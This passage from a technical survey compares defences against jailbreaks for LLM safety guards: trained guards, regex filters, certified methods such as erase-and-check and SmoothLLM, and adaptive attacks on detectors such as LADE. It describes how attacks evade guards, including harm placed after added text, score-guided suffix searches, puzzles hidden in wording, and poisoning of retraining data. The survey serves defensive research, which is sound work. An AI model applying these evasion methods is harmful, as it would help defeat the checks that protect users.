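Kanwat also marked the start and end of the untrusted text with two reserved tokens that users cannot produce by typing. Without training, the markers had no effect, and the held-out bypass rate was 76.8%. With training, they changed the results in the table by less than a point. For the trained version with markers, AUROC on unattacked text fell by 0.010, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.041 to a gain of 0.021. The test was too small to rule out a noticeable loss of accuracy.

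### Plain labels and harm at the end

Kanwat also trained Shieldstral with ordinary 0/1 labels on the same kinds of example, and predicted that this version would generalise worse or raise false alarms on structured text, but it did neither. The table compares the two methods in a simpler version of the test, where each kind of attack always used the same wording.

| Measure | Segment-max targets | 0/1 labels |
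|---|---|---|
| Bypass, held-out kinds of attack | 1.2–2.0% | 0.9–1.1% |
| Harmful texts caught, no attack | 46–47% | 83–85% |
| Harmless texts flagged, no attack | 5% | 13–15% |
| Harm placed after the added text caught | 100% | 8–9% |

Shieldstral trained on the labels caught many more harmful texts than the original guard, because the labels corrected the original's mistakes, but it also flagged more than twice as many harmless ones. Part of this difference could be a threshold effect, but Kanwat didn't save the individual scores, so the two guards can't be compared at equal false-positive rates from the published results. The guard trained on labels flagged none of the 500 harmless structured texts, but 380 of them had been in its training data.

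The last row shows the serious failure. When a text began harmlessly and the harmful part came after the added text, the guard trained on labels nearly always let it through, although the untrained guard had caught every such text. This is probably because each label described only the original text, so training rewarded the guard for ignoring whatever came after it. An attacker could then put the harmful request there.

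A third version supports this explanation. It was trained to match the original guard's score for the original text alone, without the maximum over parts. It resisted the held-out attacks nearly as well, with a bypass rate of 2.1%, but it caught only 0.8% of texts with harm at the end. The segment-max guard caught 95.5% to 98.7% of these texts, even when the harmful wording was new. A developer who measured only the bypass rate would have thought all three methods about equally good.

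The untrained guard caught 47% of harmful texts without an attack and roughly 12% under attack. Segment-max training raised the figure under attack to about 46%, and training on labels raised it to about 83%. Training on labels might be the better starting point for a service that can tolerate the extra false alarms, provided the developer also correctly labels texts whose harmful part comes at the end.

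### Other guards

The method also worked on Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters), but with more false alarms. The bypass rate on held-out kinds of attack fell from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the guard flagged 22.5% of harmless texts with harmless attack-style additions, up from 2.4%. Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) flagged 25.9% of such texts, up from 10.5%. Its bypass rate fell from 9.5% to 0.0%, which is less informative because few of these attacks worked on it to begin with.

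Kanwat doesn't know why this happened. These guards may have partly learned to detect the added text itself, even though the training included harmless examples with the same kinds of added text. Llama Guard 3 was no more likely than before to flag ordinary harmless text, so the increase would matter mainly for a service whose users often paste prompts or logs from other AI systems.

### A search that could see the score

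The attacks so far came from a fixed collection. Kanwat then let an attacker see the trained guard's score and make up to 300 attempts on each of 50 harmful texts. The attacker got 47 of the texts past the trained guard, compared with all 50 for the untrained guard.

In 34 of the 47 cases, the winning attempt used an arrangement that appeared in only 162 of the 10,000 training examples with additions and in none of the earlier held-out tests. The bypass rate of about 1% therefore applies only to the arrangement Kanwat mostly trained on. Howe and colleagues found a similar weakness in classifiers they trained on suffixes.

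Harmless text alone, with nothing that imitated the guard's format, made the trained guard fail on 26 of the 47 texts and the untrained guard on 35 of the 50. The pattern detector wasn't part of this test, but harmless text usually contains nothing for it to match, so putting it in front of the untrained guard would probably have left the number of failures about the same.

Seeing a score made a large difference to these attacks with harmless text. The attacker's first attempt, made before seeing one, got past the trained guard on only 3 of the 50 texts. The choice of material also mattered. Kanwat tried 684 versions of the format-imitating attack on every text, using only the held-out wording, and these versions succeeded on 4 of the 50. In the successful search, every winning attempt used harmless prompts from outside the held-out collection.

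Kanwat also tried an optimised 20-token string on 20 of the texts, and the trained guard failed on all 20, bringing its total failures to 49 of 50 across the three attacks. So a guard that withstands format imitation may still have little resistance to the kind of string the 2024 proposals were about. The boundary markers helped here for the first time, cutting the score-guided search's successes from 47 to 34, though the comparison used only one training run of each guard.

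Kanwat worked alone, and the paper is too recent for anybody else to have repeated the experiment. The guards in the training experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, and most results come from one or two runs. Kanwat also added the score-guided search and the held-out wording after seeing a first round of test results. Late additions like these can be chosen to favour a method, but the search made the defence look much worse, so Kanwat probably didn't add it for that reason. The gap between 23% and 1% is much too large to come from chance variation between training runs, but the exact numbers could be quite different for another guard.

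### After one example of an attack

Peng and colleagues started from a different situation, in which a developer has just discovered a new jailbreak and needs to stop others like it. They first had a language model write up to 1,000 variants of the jailbreak for other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. They then gave the variants, along with ordinary prompts, to five defences:

- Regular expressions, which are patterns that a program matches against the text. A language model wrote a pattern for each example, and revised it up to five times if it missed the jailbreak or matched a harmless prompt.
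- Guard fine-tuning, which trained Llama Guard 2 on the jailbreaks and on an equal number of harmless prompts.
- A small classifier trained on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the prompts.
- Few-shot examples, where the guard's instructions included the five known jailbreaks most similar to the new prompt.
- A defensive suffix, which the developer added to the user's prompt to remind the base model of its rules.

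Peng and colleagues tested these defences with three base models and six jailbreak strategies. They measured the attack success rate on new prompts made with the same strategies and on unseen variants of those strategies.

After one example of each familiar strategy, regular expressions and fine-tuning both cut the attack success rate on those strategies by more than a factor of 15. Fine-tuning did best, with an average reduction of 99.6% on the familiar strategies and 93.6% on the unseen variants. Regular expressions lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants. The ranking is the same as in Kanwat's test, which used different attacks and a different guard.

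Much of fine-tuning's lead came from training on variants of the observed jailbreaks. With only repeated copies of those jailbreaks, fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12% across familiar and unseen attacks, and the defensive suffix did better. Adding all the variants cut fine-tuning's rate ninefold, to about 1.3%, but only roughly halved the rates for regular expressions and the embedding classifier. A developer who has one example and can't generate variants of it therefore shouldn't expect training to have the same advantage.

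All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts, and fine-tuning increased refusals the least. After training, Peng and colleagues reset the guard's threshold so that the system refused the same share of prompts in the training data as before. The guard therefore probably didn't stop more attacks simply by becoming stricter. But the harmless training prompts and the test prompts both came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues point out that part of the good result may come from the guard adapting to that collection.

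A list of regular expressions has no comparable threshold. Peng and colleagues wrote patterns for roughly 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and flagged a prompt if any pattern matched. If each of 5,000 patterns matched one harmless prompt in a million, with no overlap, the list would flag 0.5% of harmless prompts, five times a limit of 0.1%. The developer would need to test each pattern on millions of prompts to notice these matches. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, mentions that patterns have the advantages of being transparent and taking little compute. A developer can find the pattern that blocked a customer's message and delete it, which isn't possible with a guard's weights.

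None of the six strategies used an optimised prefix or suffix, so the experiment tests how the two defences generalise more than how they handle adversarial strings. The experiment also assumes that somebody notices the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues say that a rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage.

### Keeping the defence up to date

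A defence may become less effective over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining the detector every week lowered its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. People labelled only the first month of prompts, and later retraining used the detector's own labels. This works when jailbreaks change gradually, because the detector still recognises most of the new ones and labels them correctly. If it labels a completely new kind of attack as harmless, retraining reinforces the error.

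Piet and colleagues built a second method for that case. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines the jailbreak with several requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model answers them. The method was better at finding optimised suffixes that were not in the detector's training data, but it missed 4.1% of the other jailbreaks even at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could label the new attacks for training.

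The study included no string filter, but a fixed list of patterns would probably become outdated at least as quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) argues that a new form of attack matches none of a developer's existing rules, and favours retraining the guard on failures found in real traffic. But retraining can let attackers corrupt the guard by planting manipulated examples among the jailbreaks it learns from, as Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison*.

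### Where filters do better

The main exception to training's lead is in *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026), which tested Laya, a small model that chooses between named options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. An attacker adds text to the message to change the choice. Laya isn't a guard, but its task is close enough to a guard's to be informative, because both models read untrusted text and return a verdict.

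Khan and P wrote a filter that removes suspicious sentences and repairs altered characters. They designed it using four kinds of attack and froze its code before testing it on any others. They also trained Laya on the same four kinds. The table gives the average success rate of each attack before and after the defence, counting only messages that the model classified correctly without an attack. The starting rates differ because the trained model was compared with its own control, which was trained on the same number of extra messages without attacks.

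| Attack | Filter | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentences of familiar kinds | 22.9% → 6.5% | 20.0% → 0.4% |
| Added sentences of new kinds | 36.8% → 27.0% | 33.4% → 3.4% |
| Hidden character changes of new kinds | 34.9% → 23.7% | about 35% → 32% |

For added sentences, the pattern is the same as with guards. The filter removed most of the attacks it was designed for but only about a quarter of the new ones, while training removed about nine in ten of the new ones. For hidden character changes, filtering worked better than training. A program can turn an altered character back into the original, so the model reads the original message. Training has to teach the model to understand many damaged versions of the same words, which it largely failed to do.

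Khan and P wrote a second filter with all the kinds of attack in mind. It cut the success rate of the new character changes to 1.5% and of the new sentences to 15.5%. A filter's test result therefore depends heavily on what its designer already knew, just as the detector's result in Kanwat's test depended on the languages in its list. Even this second filter did worse than training on the new sentences.

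The first filter had no effect on accuracy for unattacked messages. Training lowered it by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.6 to a gain of 0.5. Khan and P trained only one model for each set of attacks, on messages written by a language model, so small differences are weak evidence.

They also calculated what would happen if an attacker could choose the best of 34 attacks for each message. None of the 34 belonged to the four kinds used to build the two defences.

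| Defence | Average attack | Best of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 87% |
| Filter | 18% | 84% |
| Training | 5% | 58% |

Training still did better, but an average attack success rate of 5% greatly understates the risk, because at least one of the 34 attacks worked on 58% of messages. If the attacks had succeeded independently, that figure would have been about 84%, so the successful attacks tended to work on the same messages.

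*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) found the same ranking with attacks that adapted to the defence. The filters in its comparison were weak. Adversarial training made its own detector considerably more resistant to adaptive attacks than the version without it, but also somewhat less useful. Training on simple paraphrases gave some protection against much stronger attacks that the detector had never seen. But in Kanwat's test, a small amount of searching undid nearly all the benefit of training, so how much training protects seems to depend on which attacks it covers and how the attacker searches.

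## Can a guard be proved to withstand added text?

A guard can be proved to withstand added strings, but only up to a chosen length, and only for harmful texts that it already flags without the string. Kumar and colleagues proved this for a procedure called erase-and-check, which runs an ordinary guard many times on shortened copies of each text. The proof covers strings that nobody has found yet, whereas a test shows only that the attacks somebody tried have failed. Kanwat's trained guard, for example, did well on held-out attacks but not against a search for new ones.

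### Erase-and-check

The developer chooses a maximum length d, such as 20 tokens. For each text, erase-and-check then works as follows:

1. It runs the guard on the whole text.
2. It deletes the last token and runs the guard on the remainder, then does the same with the last two tokens deleted, and so on up to d.
3. It flags the text if the guard flagged the whole text or any remainder.

The proof takes three lines. Let F(x) be 1 if the guard flags text x and 0 if it doesn't, and let EC(x) be erase-and-check's verdict on x. Suppose an attacker adds a string α of at most d tokens to the end of a harmful text P.

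- One of the remainders of P + α has exactly the tokens of α deleted, so it is P.
- Erase-and-check flags a text if the guard flags any remainder, so EC(P + α) ≥ F(P).
- Averaged over many harmful texts, the share that erase-and-check catches under attack is therefore at least the share that the guard catches with no attack.

The proof holds however the attacker found the string, even if the attacker has the guard's weights and knows about the defence. The developer can also calculate the guaranteed rate without any adversarial strings, by testing the guard on clean harmful texts.

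Kumar and colleagues did this with two guards. One was Llama 2, a chat model they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The other was DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and DistilBERT caught all 120 in its test set, so their certified rates are 92% and 100%.

Those rates apply to one collection of blunt requests, which the DistilBERT guard had also trained on. The guaranteed rate is lower with a weaker guard or harder texts. In Kanwat's test, ShieldGemma flagged only 28% of harmful texts with no attack, so erase-and-check would have guaranteed detection of just that 28%. The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't change the request itself. The guarantee doesn't cover a request reworded so that the guard no longer flags it, and Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

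The proof also doesn't quite match practice, because it counts tokens while users send characters. If the start of the added string merges with the last word of the request into a single token, deleting whole tokens won't leave exactly the original request. The developer could delete characters instead, but that would take several times as many checks.

### Prefixes, insertions and scattered tokens

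The same argument works for a prefix if the procedure deletes tokens from the front. If a response consists of a prefix of up to 20 tokens followed by harmful text, one of the 20 remainders is the harmful text alone. An output guard could use this version against the attack in *PRP*.

Deleting from the front would probably take more compute, though, because a left-to-right guard can't reuse its work from one remainder to the next, as it can with deletions from the end. An output guard that scores a response at every token would need to keep 21 running scores instead of one.

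If the string could be anywhere in the text, the procedure has to try deleting each block of up to d tokens. If the attacker could scatter single tokens through the text, the procedure has to try deleting every combination of up to d tokens. The table shows how many checks a 40-token text would need, including the check of the whole text.

| Where the added tokens may be | Most tokens added | Checks |
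|---|---|---|
| At the end (or at the start) | 20 | 21 |
| Anywhere, in one block | 20 | 611 |
| Scattered | 3 | 10,701 |
| Scattered | 20 | about 619 billion |

The third row is the sum of 1 way to delete nothing, 40 ways to delete one token, 780 ways to delete two and 9,880 ways to delete three.

Kumar and colleagues measured the cost on 120 harmless prompts, using the DistilBERT guard and one A100 GPU.

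| Added text covered | Harmless prompts flagged | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One block of up to 10 tokens | 1.7% | 0.28 s |
| One block of up to 30 tokens | 1.7% | 0.30 s |
| Up to 2 scattered tokens | 0% | 0.32 s |
| Up to 4 scattered tokens | 0% | 4.59 s |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | 0.8% | 28.11 s |

The test prompts averaged only 14 tokens, so the times reported for blocks are shorter than they would be in a real service. They barely rise as the maximum block length goes from 10 to 30 tokens, because most prompts were too short to contain the longer blocks. A 1,000-token prompt would need 19,811 checks to cover one block of up to 20 tokens. With Llama 2 as the guard, the researchers tested only blocks of up to 12 tokens or up to 3 scattered tokens.

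For suffixes, by contrast, running 21 checks with a small guard could be practical. Those checks don't cover a suffix of 21 tokens, but doubling d from 20 to 40 takes only 20 more checks.

### The price in false alarms

As with a windowed perplexity filter, extra checks add false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.5% per check, 21 independent checks would flag

1 − (1 − 0.005)^21 ≈ 10%

of harmless texts. Real mistakes aren't independent, because two remainders that differ by one token usually get the same verdict, so the true figure should lie somewhere between 0.5% and 10%. To stay within a limit of 0.1% with independent mistakes, the guard could make only one mistake in about 21,000 checks.

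In the suffix tests, erase-and-check flagged fewer than 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and fewer than 2% with DistilBERT, for every d up to 30. The prompts were plain questions written by ChatGPT, on topics such as solar energy and Marie Curie. A rate of 1.7% for the DistilBERT guard means two false alarms in 120 prompts, so the true rate could be nearly 6%. Even 1.7% is 17 times the limit that Cunningham and colleagues set for refusals.

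Some false alarms follow from the guarantee. "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, but deleting its last three words leaves "How do I kill a child", which a good guard should flag. Erase-and-check must then flag the full question too, because it has no way to distinguish an adversarial string from words that make the question harmless.

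Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms by training DistilBERT on fragments of harmless prompts, labelled as harmless. This helps with fragments that only look odd. But for the fragment above, it would train the guard to pass a text that is harmful on its own, which lowers the detection rate that the guarantee depends on. Raising the threshold also lowers the certified rate, because the guard then flags fewer clean harmful texts.

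### Faster versions without a guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also tested three versions that skip most of the checks. They attacked the DistilBERT guard with optimised suffixes of up to 20 tokens. At 20 tokens, the guard on its own missed every harmful prompt.

- RandEC checks a random selection of the remainders. With 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each.
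- GreedyEC repeatedly deletes whichever token's removal raises the harmful score most. After nine rounds, it caught more than 94% in under 0.06 seconds each, and flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts.
- GradEC uses the guard's gradients to choose what to delete. It caught 76% after 100 rounds, in under 0.4 seconds each.

RandEC's detection rate is higher than the proof accounts for. When the suffix has 20 tokens, only one of the 20 remainders is the original text, so a random 30% of them would include it 30% of the time. To catch more than 90%, the guard must also have flagged many remainders that still contained part of the string. The strings seem to have stopped working when they lost a few tokens. No theorem guarantees that, and these strings were made to fool the plain guard, so they didn't have to work after deletions.

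### Voting on altered copies

Randomised smoothing uses this fragility. It makes random changes to several copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and takes a vote. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chat models. It changes a set share of the characters in each copy, such as 10%, and gets an answer to each. A separate check decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. A developer could apply the same method to a guard and take a vote on its verdicts.

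Without the defence, optimised suffixes succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. Both rates fell below 1% when the defence used more than six copies of the prompt with randomly replaced characters. The defence also halved the success rate of an attack that uses readable prompts against Vicuna and GPT-4.

The damaged text makes the model less useful. With 5% of the characters changed in each of 20 copies of the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues found that answering the original prompt when the vote found no attack avoided the loss on another test. A smoothed guard would have the same advantage, because the base model would still read the original prompt. However, the guard would have to judge text full of typos.

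The guarantee in *SmoothLLM* rests on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. If p is the chance that a randomly altered copy doesn't produce a harmful answer, the chance that a vote over N copies stops the attack is

Σ C(N, t) · p^t · (1 − p)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Under the assumption, p is simply the chance that at least k of the random changes fall inside the suffix, which the developer can calculate from the lengths of the prompt and the suffix.

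If p is 0.8, a vote over ten altered copies stops the attack 99.4% of the time. But if a sturdier string lowers p to 0.4, the vote stops it only 37% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a single altered copy.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. The attack success rate fell gradually as they changed more characters, and never reached zero. For one type of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

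success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which gives 4.4% after six changed characters and levels off at 1.3%.

They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that a suffix with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. In their example, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, they conclude that ten copies are typically enough to guarantee 95% protection.

The estimate of ε is the weak point because it comes from a curve averaged over many suffixes, while the formula needs a value that holds for each suffix. An average of about 5% could mean that every suffix survives in 5% of altered copies, in which case a vote over ten copies stops almost all of them. But the average would be about the same if one suffix in twenty survived in nearly every copy. The vote wouldn't stop that suffix, and an attacker needs only one. The estimate also comes from only two existing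 attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that the curve may look different for other attacks and models.

Erase-and-check needs no such measurement, because it flags a text if even one remainder is flagged. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a majority vote, it could guarantee protection only against suffixes of up to d/2 tokens, or 10 instead of 20. Attackers have little to gain from making harmless texts look harmful, so the method protects only harmful verdicts and can do without the majority vote.

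Both methods depend on where the text is added. Pratap and colleagues point out that the certificate doesn't apply to attacks that don't fit the stated pattern, so against those the user has only whatever protection the underlying model provides.

### Certificates from 2026

Work from 2026 mostly extends smoothing. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis intended to cover any smoothing defence, including those protecting models whose weights the developer can't see.

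*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) analyses a classifier that votes on random selections of a text. Each vote sees k of the text's N pieces. If the attacker changes r pieces, the chance that a selection contains none of them is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

The attacker can influence only the remaining 1 − ρ of the votes. In the worst case, they all switch sides, so the original verdict stands if it led by more than 2(1 − ρ). With 100 pieces, 10 per selection and 5 changed pieces, ρ is 0.58, so the verdict needs a lead of 83 points, such as 92% to 8%. If the attacker changes 20 pieces, ρ falls to about 0.10, and no lead is large enough.

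The theorem as printed sets a lower threshold, 1 − 2ρ, which seems to be a mistake. When ρ is 0.5, it would certify any majority verdict, although the attacker could change half of all the votes. With the stricter threshold, the method could protect a long text against a few changed words, but probably not a short request against a suffix of the same length.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to verify guards without considering strings at all. A guard's last layer turns a list of activations h_1, …, h_n into a score by computing z = Σ w_i h_i + b and squeezing z into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers recorded the activations of 10,000 toxic texts and drew the smallest box around them, with each h_i between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. The lowest value of z anywhere in the box is

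z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.

If z_min is above the threshold, the guard flags every point in the box. None of the three trained classifiers passed this test, even with several smaller boxes.

This doesn't show that the guards miss any real text. The lowest point combines the least toxic value of every activation, and perhaps no text produces that combination. Kezins and colleagues can't turn such a point back into text. They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and estimated that the guards would flag 90%, 80% and 55% of points drawn from those distributions. Neither result covers added strings, because a string could push a text's activations outside the box or into an unlikely part of the distribution.

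### Arguments that filtering must fail

Two theoretical papers argue that no guard can be reliable in general. Neither contradicts erase-and-check's guarantee, because both concern attackers who hide the harmful content.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make two arguments about judging text by its meaning. The first uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permissible. A guard that had to recognise all malicious code would face this problem. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though checking what a program does is still hard in practice.

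Their second argument concerns outputs of limited length. Suppose a guard permits text a and forbids text b. A user asks the base model to encode its answer with a rule that turns b into a, receives a, and reverses the rule to recover b. If the guard must forbid every encoding of a forbidden text, it must forbid a as well. The same reasoning applies to any permitted text, so the guard has to forbid everything or permit everything.

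The argument assumes that the model can apply whatever encoding the user requests, and that the guard doesn't know which encodings the user can reverse. The threat it describes is also limited, because a user who designs a rule that turns b into a must already know b. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a general method, such as encryption. They do not claim a similar impossibility result for guards that check inputs.

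An adversarial suffix leaves the harmful request in plain words, and the guard recognises the request once the suffix is erased. If the request were encrypted, the guard would let it through even without a suffix, so erase-and-check would guarantee nothing about it.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to reach a stronger conclusion about inputs. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The attacker puts a harmful request in such a puzzle, then encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The base model has time to solve the puzzle, but a guard that runs for much less time doesn't, and it can't distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones.

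The theorem holds under four conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved.
- The guard runs much faster than the base model and can't see inside it.
- Harmless prompts are varied enough for their wording to carry a hidden message.
- The base model is one that the researchers constructed to find and solve these puzzles.

The last condition is the most restrictive. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model can exist. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that attacks on cryptographic systems have often seemed contrived until somebody used them. They also prove versions in which the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the attacker uses the model's public key. These versions hold even against much slower guards, but still require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

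Their result for output guards holds even when the guard is more powerful than the base model. It assumes that neither the guard nor the model has access to the measure of harm, so it applies to answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a complicated business plan with damaging consequences. It has little bearing on harmful answers that the guard would recognise without a prefix.

In all the versions about inputs, the attacker controls the wording of the whole prompt, and the prompt contains no readable harmful request. A bounded string added to a readable request is much easier to defend against, so a proof of a few lines can cover it. In practice, the theorem is a warning about guards much weaker than the models they protect, since the base model may understand a disguised request that the guard can't. The main theorem's speed condition wouldn't apply to a guard as capable as the base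 model, but Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to find a way to align the guard itself.

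## Do the defences hold when the attacker knows them?

The defences mostly do not hold when the attacker knows them. In a recent test, an attack aimed at both the base model and its guard got past two of four public guard models every time, and past a third model in 49 of 50 cases. Some newer defences that set traps for the attacker's search did better in their developers' own tests, but they partly depend on keeping the traps secret.

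### Why stored attacks flatter a defence

A stored attack is a string optimised earlier, usually against a model without the defence. Testing a defence with it shows only whether that string still works, but an attacker who knows about the defence would search for a new one. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) found that adversarially trained chat models withstood every stored string but almost always failed against strings found by a new, longer search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that researchers should test defences against attackers who adapt to them.

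Average results on stored attacks also don't show the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing the guard, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Kanwat's trained guard, for example, missed about 1% of held-out attacks but failed on 47 of 50 texts when the attacker had up to 300 attempts.

A fair test therefore fixes four things in advance:

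- **The attacker's knowledge.** The attacker may have the weights, the scores or only the verdicts, and may or may not know about each part of the defence.
- **The number of queries.** Every defence in a comparison should face a search of the same size.
- **The success criterion.** Getting a text past the guard is easier than getting a harmful answer out of the whole system.
- **The false-positive rate.** A guard that flags everything withstands every attack, so the guards should flag the same share of harmless texts.

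If researchers choose the length of the attacker's search and the threshold after seeing the results, they can stop the search just before it succeeds, or lower the threshold until the attack fails. Even a fair test can't give a guarantee like erase-and-check's, because a better attack might still succeed.

### A detector that uses the base model

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, ran adaptive attacks on four guard models and on their own detector, LADE. LADE uses the base model itself rather than a separate model. When a base model trained to refuse harmful requests receives one, the probabilities of the possible first tokens of its answer change before it writes anything. "Sorry" becomes more likely, and the probabilities of hundreds of less obvious tokens shift too.

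LADE turns these shifts into a verdict in four steps:

1. The developer gives a safety-trained model 253 harmful and 249 harmless requests. For each token *v*, the developer calculates |μ_h(v) − μ_b(v)|, where μ_h(v) is the token's average probability of coming first after a harmful request and μ_b(v) is the same average for harmless requests. LADE keeps the 500 tokens with the largest gaps.
2. The developer finds the corresponding tokens in the vocabulary of the base model that LADE will protect.
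3. For each request in a reference set of harmful requests, LADE records the base model's probabilities for those 500 tokens and rescales them to add up to 1.
4. LADE does the same for each new request and measures its average distance from the five nearest reference requests. It flags the request if this distance is no greater than a threshold, which the developer sets so that about 90% of the reference requests fall within it.

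Suppose that LADE used three tokens instead of 500, and that the five nearest harmful requests all had the values 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A new request with the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would be at a distance of 0.14 from them, and one with the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would be at a distance of 0.85. With a threshold of 0.3, LADE would flag only the first request.

The less obvious tokens matter a lot for some base models. With Qwen2 7B, a version of LADE that used only refusal words flagged 46% of harmless requests, and adding the other tokens raised overall accuracy from 71% to 97%. LADE also needs a safety-trained base model. On one collection of harmful requests, it caught 91% with the safety-trained version of Gemma 7B and none with the version without safety training.

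LADE takes little extra computation because the base model calculates these probabilities anyway. It took 34 milliseconds per request in Lee and colleagues' test, compared with 86 for Llama Guard 4 and 553 for WildGuard.

### What the adaptive attack did

The ordinary attack in this test searched for a suffix that would make the base model, Llama 3 8B, start a harmful answer. The adaptive attack also tried to make the guard pass the prompt. The attacker knew everything about LADE, including the 500 tokens, the reference set and the threshold. Every search was allowed 200 steps with 128 candidate suffixes per step, or 25,600 candidates per prompt. The table gives the share of attacked prompts that each detector caught.

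| Detector | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack (50 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| LADE | 100% | 48% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 99.7% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 100% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 91.7% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 61.3% | 0% |

LADE caught 24 of the 50 prompts, WildGuard 11 and Llama Guard 3 one. With 50 prompts, the true rate for LADE could be from about 35% to 62%, but its lead over WildGuard is probably too large to be due to chance.

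The two columns probably cover different prompts. A share of 91.7% isn't possible with 50 prompts, but it fits 275 out of 300, and Lee and colleagues had 50 such prompts for each of six base models. The exact size of each fall is therefore uncertain, though this hardly matters for Llama Guard 4, which caught nothing under the adaptive attack.

LADE achieved its lead while flagging only about 0.1% of roughly 1,500 ordinary questions and instructions, compared with 1.3% for Llama Guard 4 and 1.5% for WildGuard. It raised more false alarms on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, and the rate depended heavily on the base model. In four collections of such requests, the rate ranged from 0% to 3.9% with Llama 3 8B and from 6.3% to 28% with Mistral 7B.

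Lee and colleagues attribute LADE's advantage to its signal coming from the base model. An attacker can fool a separate guard without affecting the base model, so fooling the guard interferes little with getting a harmful answer. To fool LADE, the attacker has to change the base model's first-token probabilities so that they no longer resemble those for a harmful request, while still getting a harmful answer from the same model.

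That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't confirm it, because Lee and colleagues report only whether each detector caught the prompt, not whether the base model then gave a harmful answer. In their other experiments, the ordinary suffix attack got no harmful answers from the undefended Llama 3 8B in 50 attempts. The base model may therefore have refused some of the 26 prompts that got past LADE and many of those that got past the guards. It's also possible that this kind of search is worse at increasing a distance than at lowering a guard's score.

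### Adding the evasions and attacking again

A developer can update LADE without any training by adding prompts that evaded it to the examples it compares requests with. Lee and colleagues collected such prompts from an attack that writes readable text, recorded their first-token probabilities in a second reference set, and flagged any request that was close to this set or the original.

On other prompts from the same attack, the share caught rose from 42.0% to 93.5%. The share of harmless requests flagged also rose, from 2.2% to 5.4%, which is 54 times the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues don't show how much of the improvement they could have got by only changing the original threshold to flag 5.4% of harmless requests.

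The 93.5% came from stored attacks, which nobody had optimised against the extended version. Lee and colleagues then ran the adaptive attack again on that version with Llama 3 8B, and the share of prompts it caught fell from 96% to 48%. The original LADE caught 24% under this stronger attack, so the added examples still doubled the share caught.

LADE can fail on some base models even without an adaptive attack. On Gemma 7B, the readable attack got harmful answers to 41 of 50 prompts with LADE and 42 with no defence. Lee and colleagues found that this attack moves Gemma's first-token probabilities away from those of the reference requests, which is what an attacker who knew the defence would try to do.

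### Traps in a classifier

An attacker's search follows the classifier's responses, which the developer controls through training, so the developer can try to choose where the search ends up. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) builds a defence on this idea, borrowed from the honeypots that security teams set up as decoys for intruders. The defence is meant to stop universal triggers, another name for universal strings. A two-word trigger lowered the accuracy of one small classifier of film reviews to below 3%.

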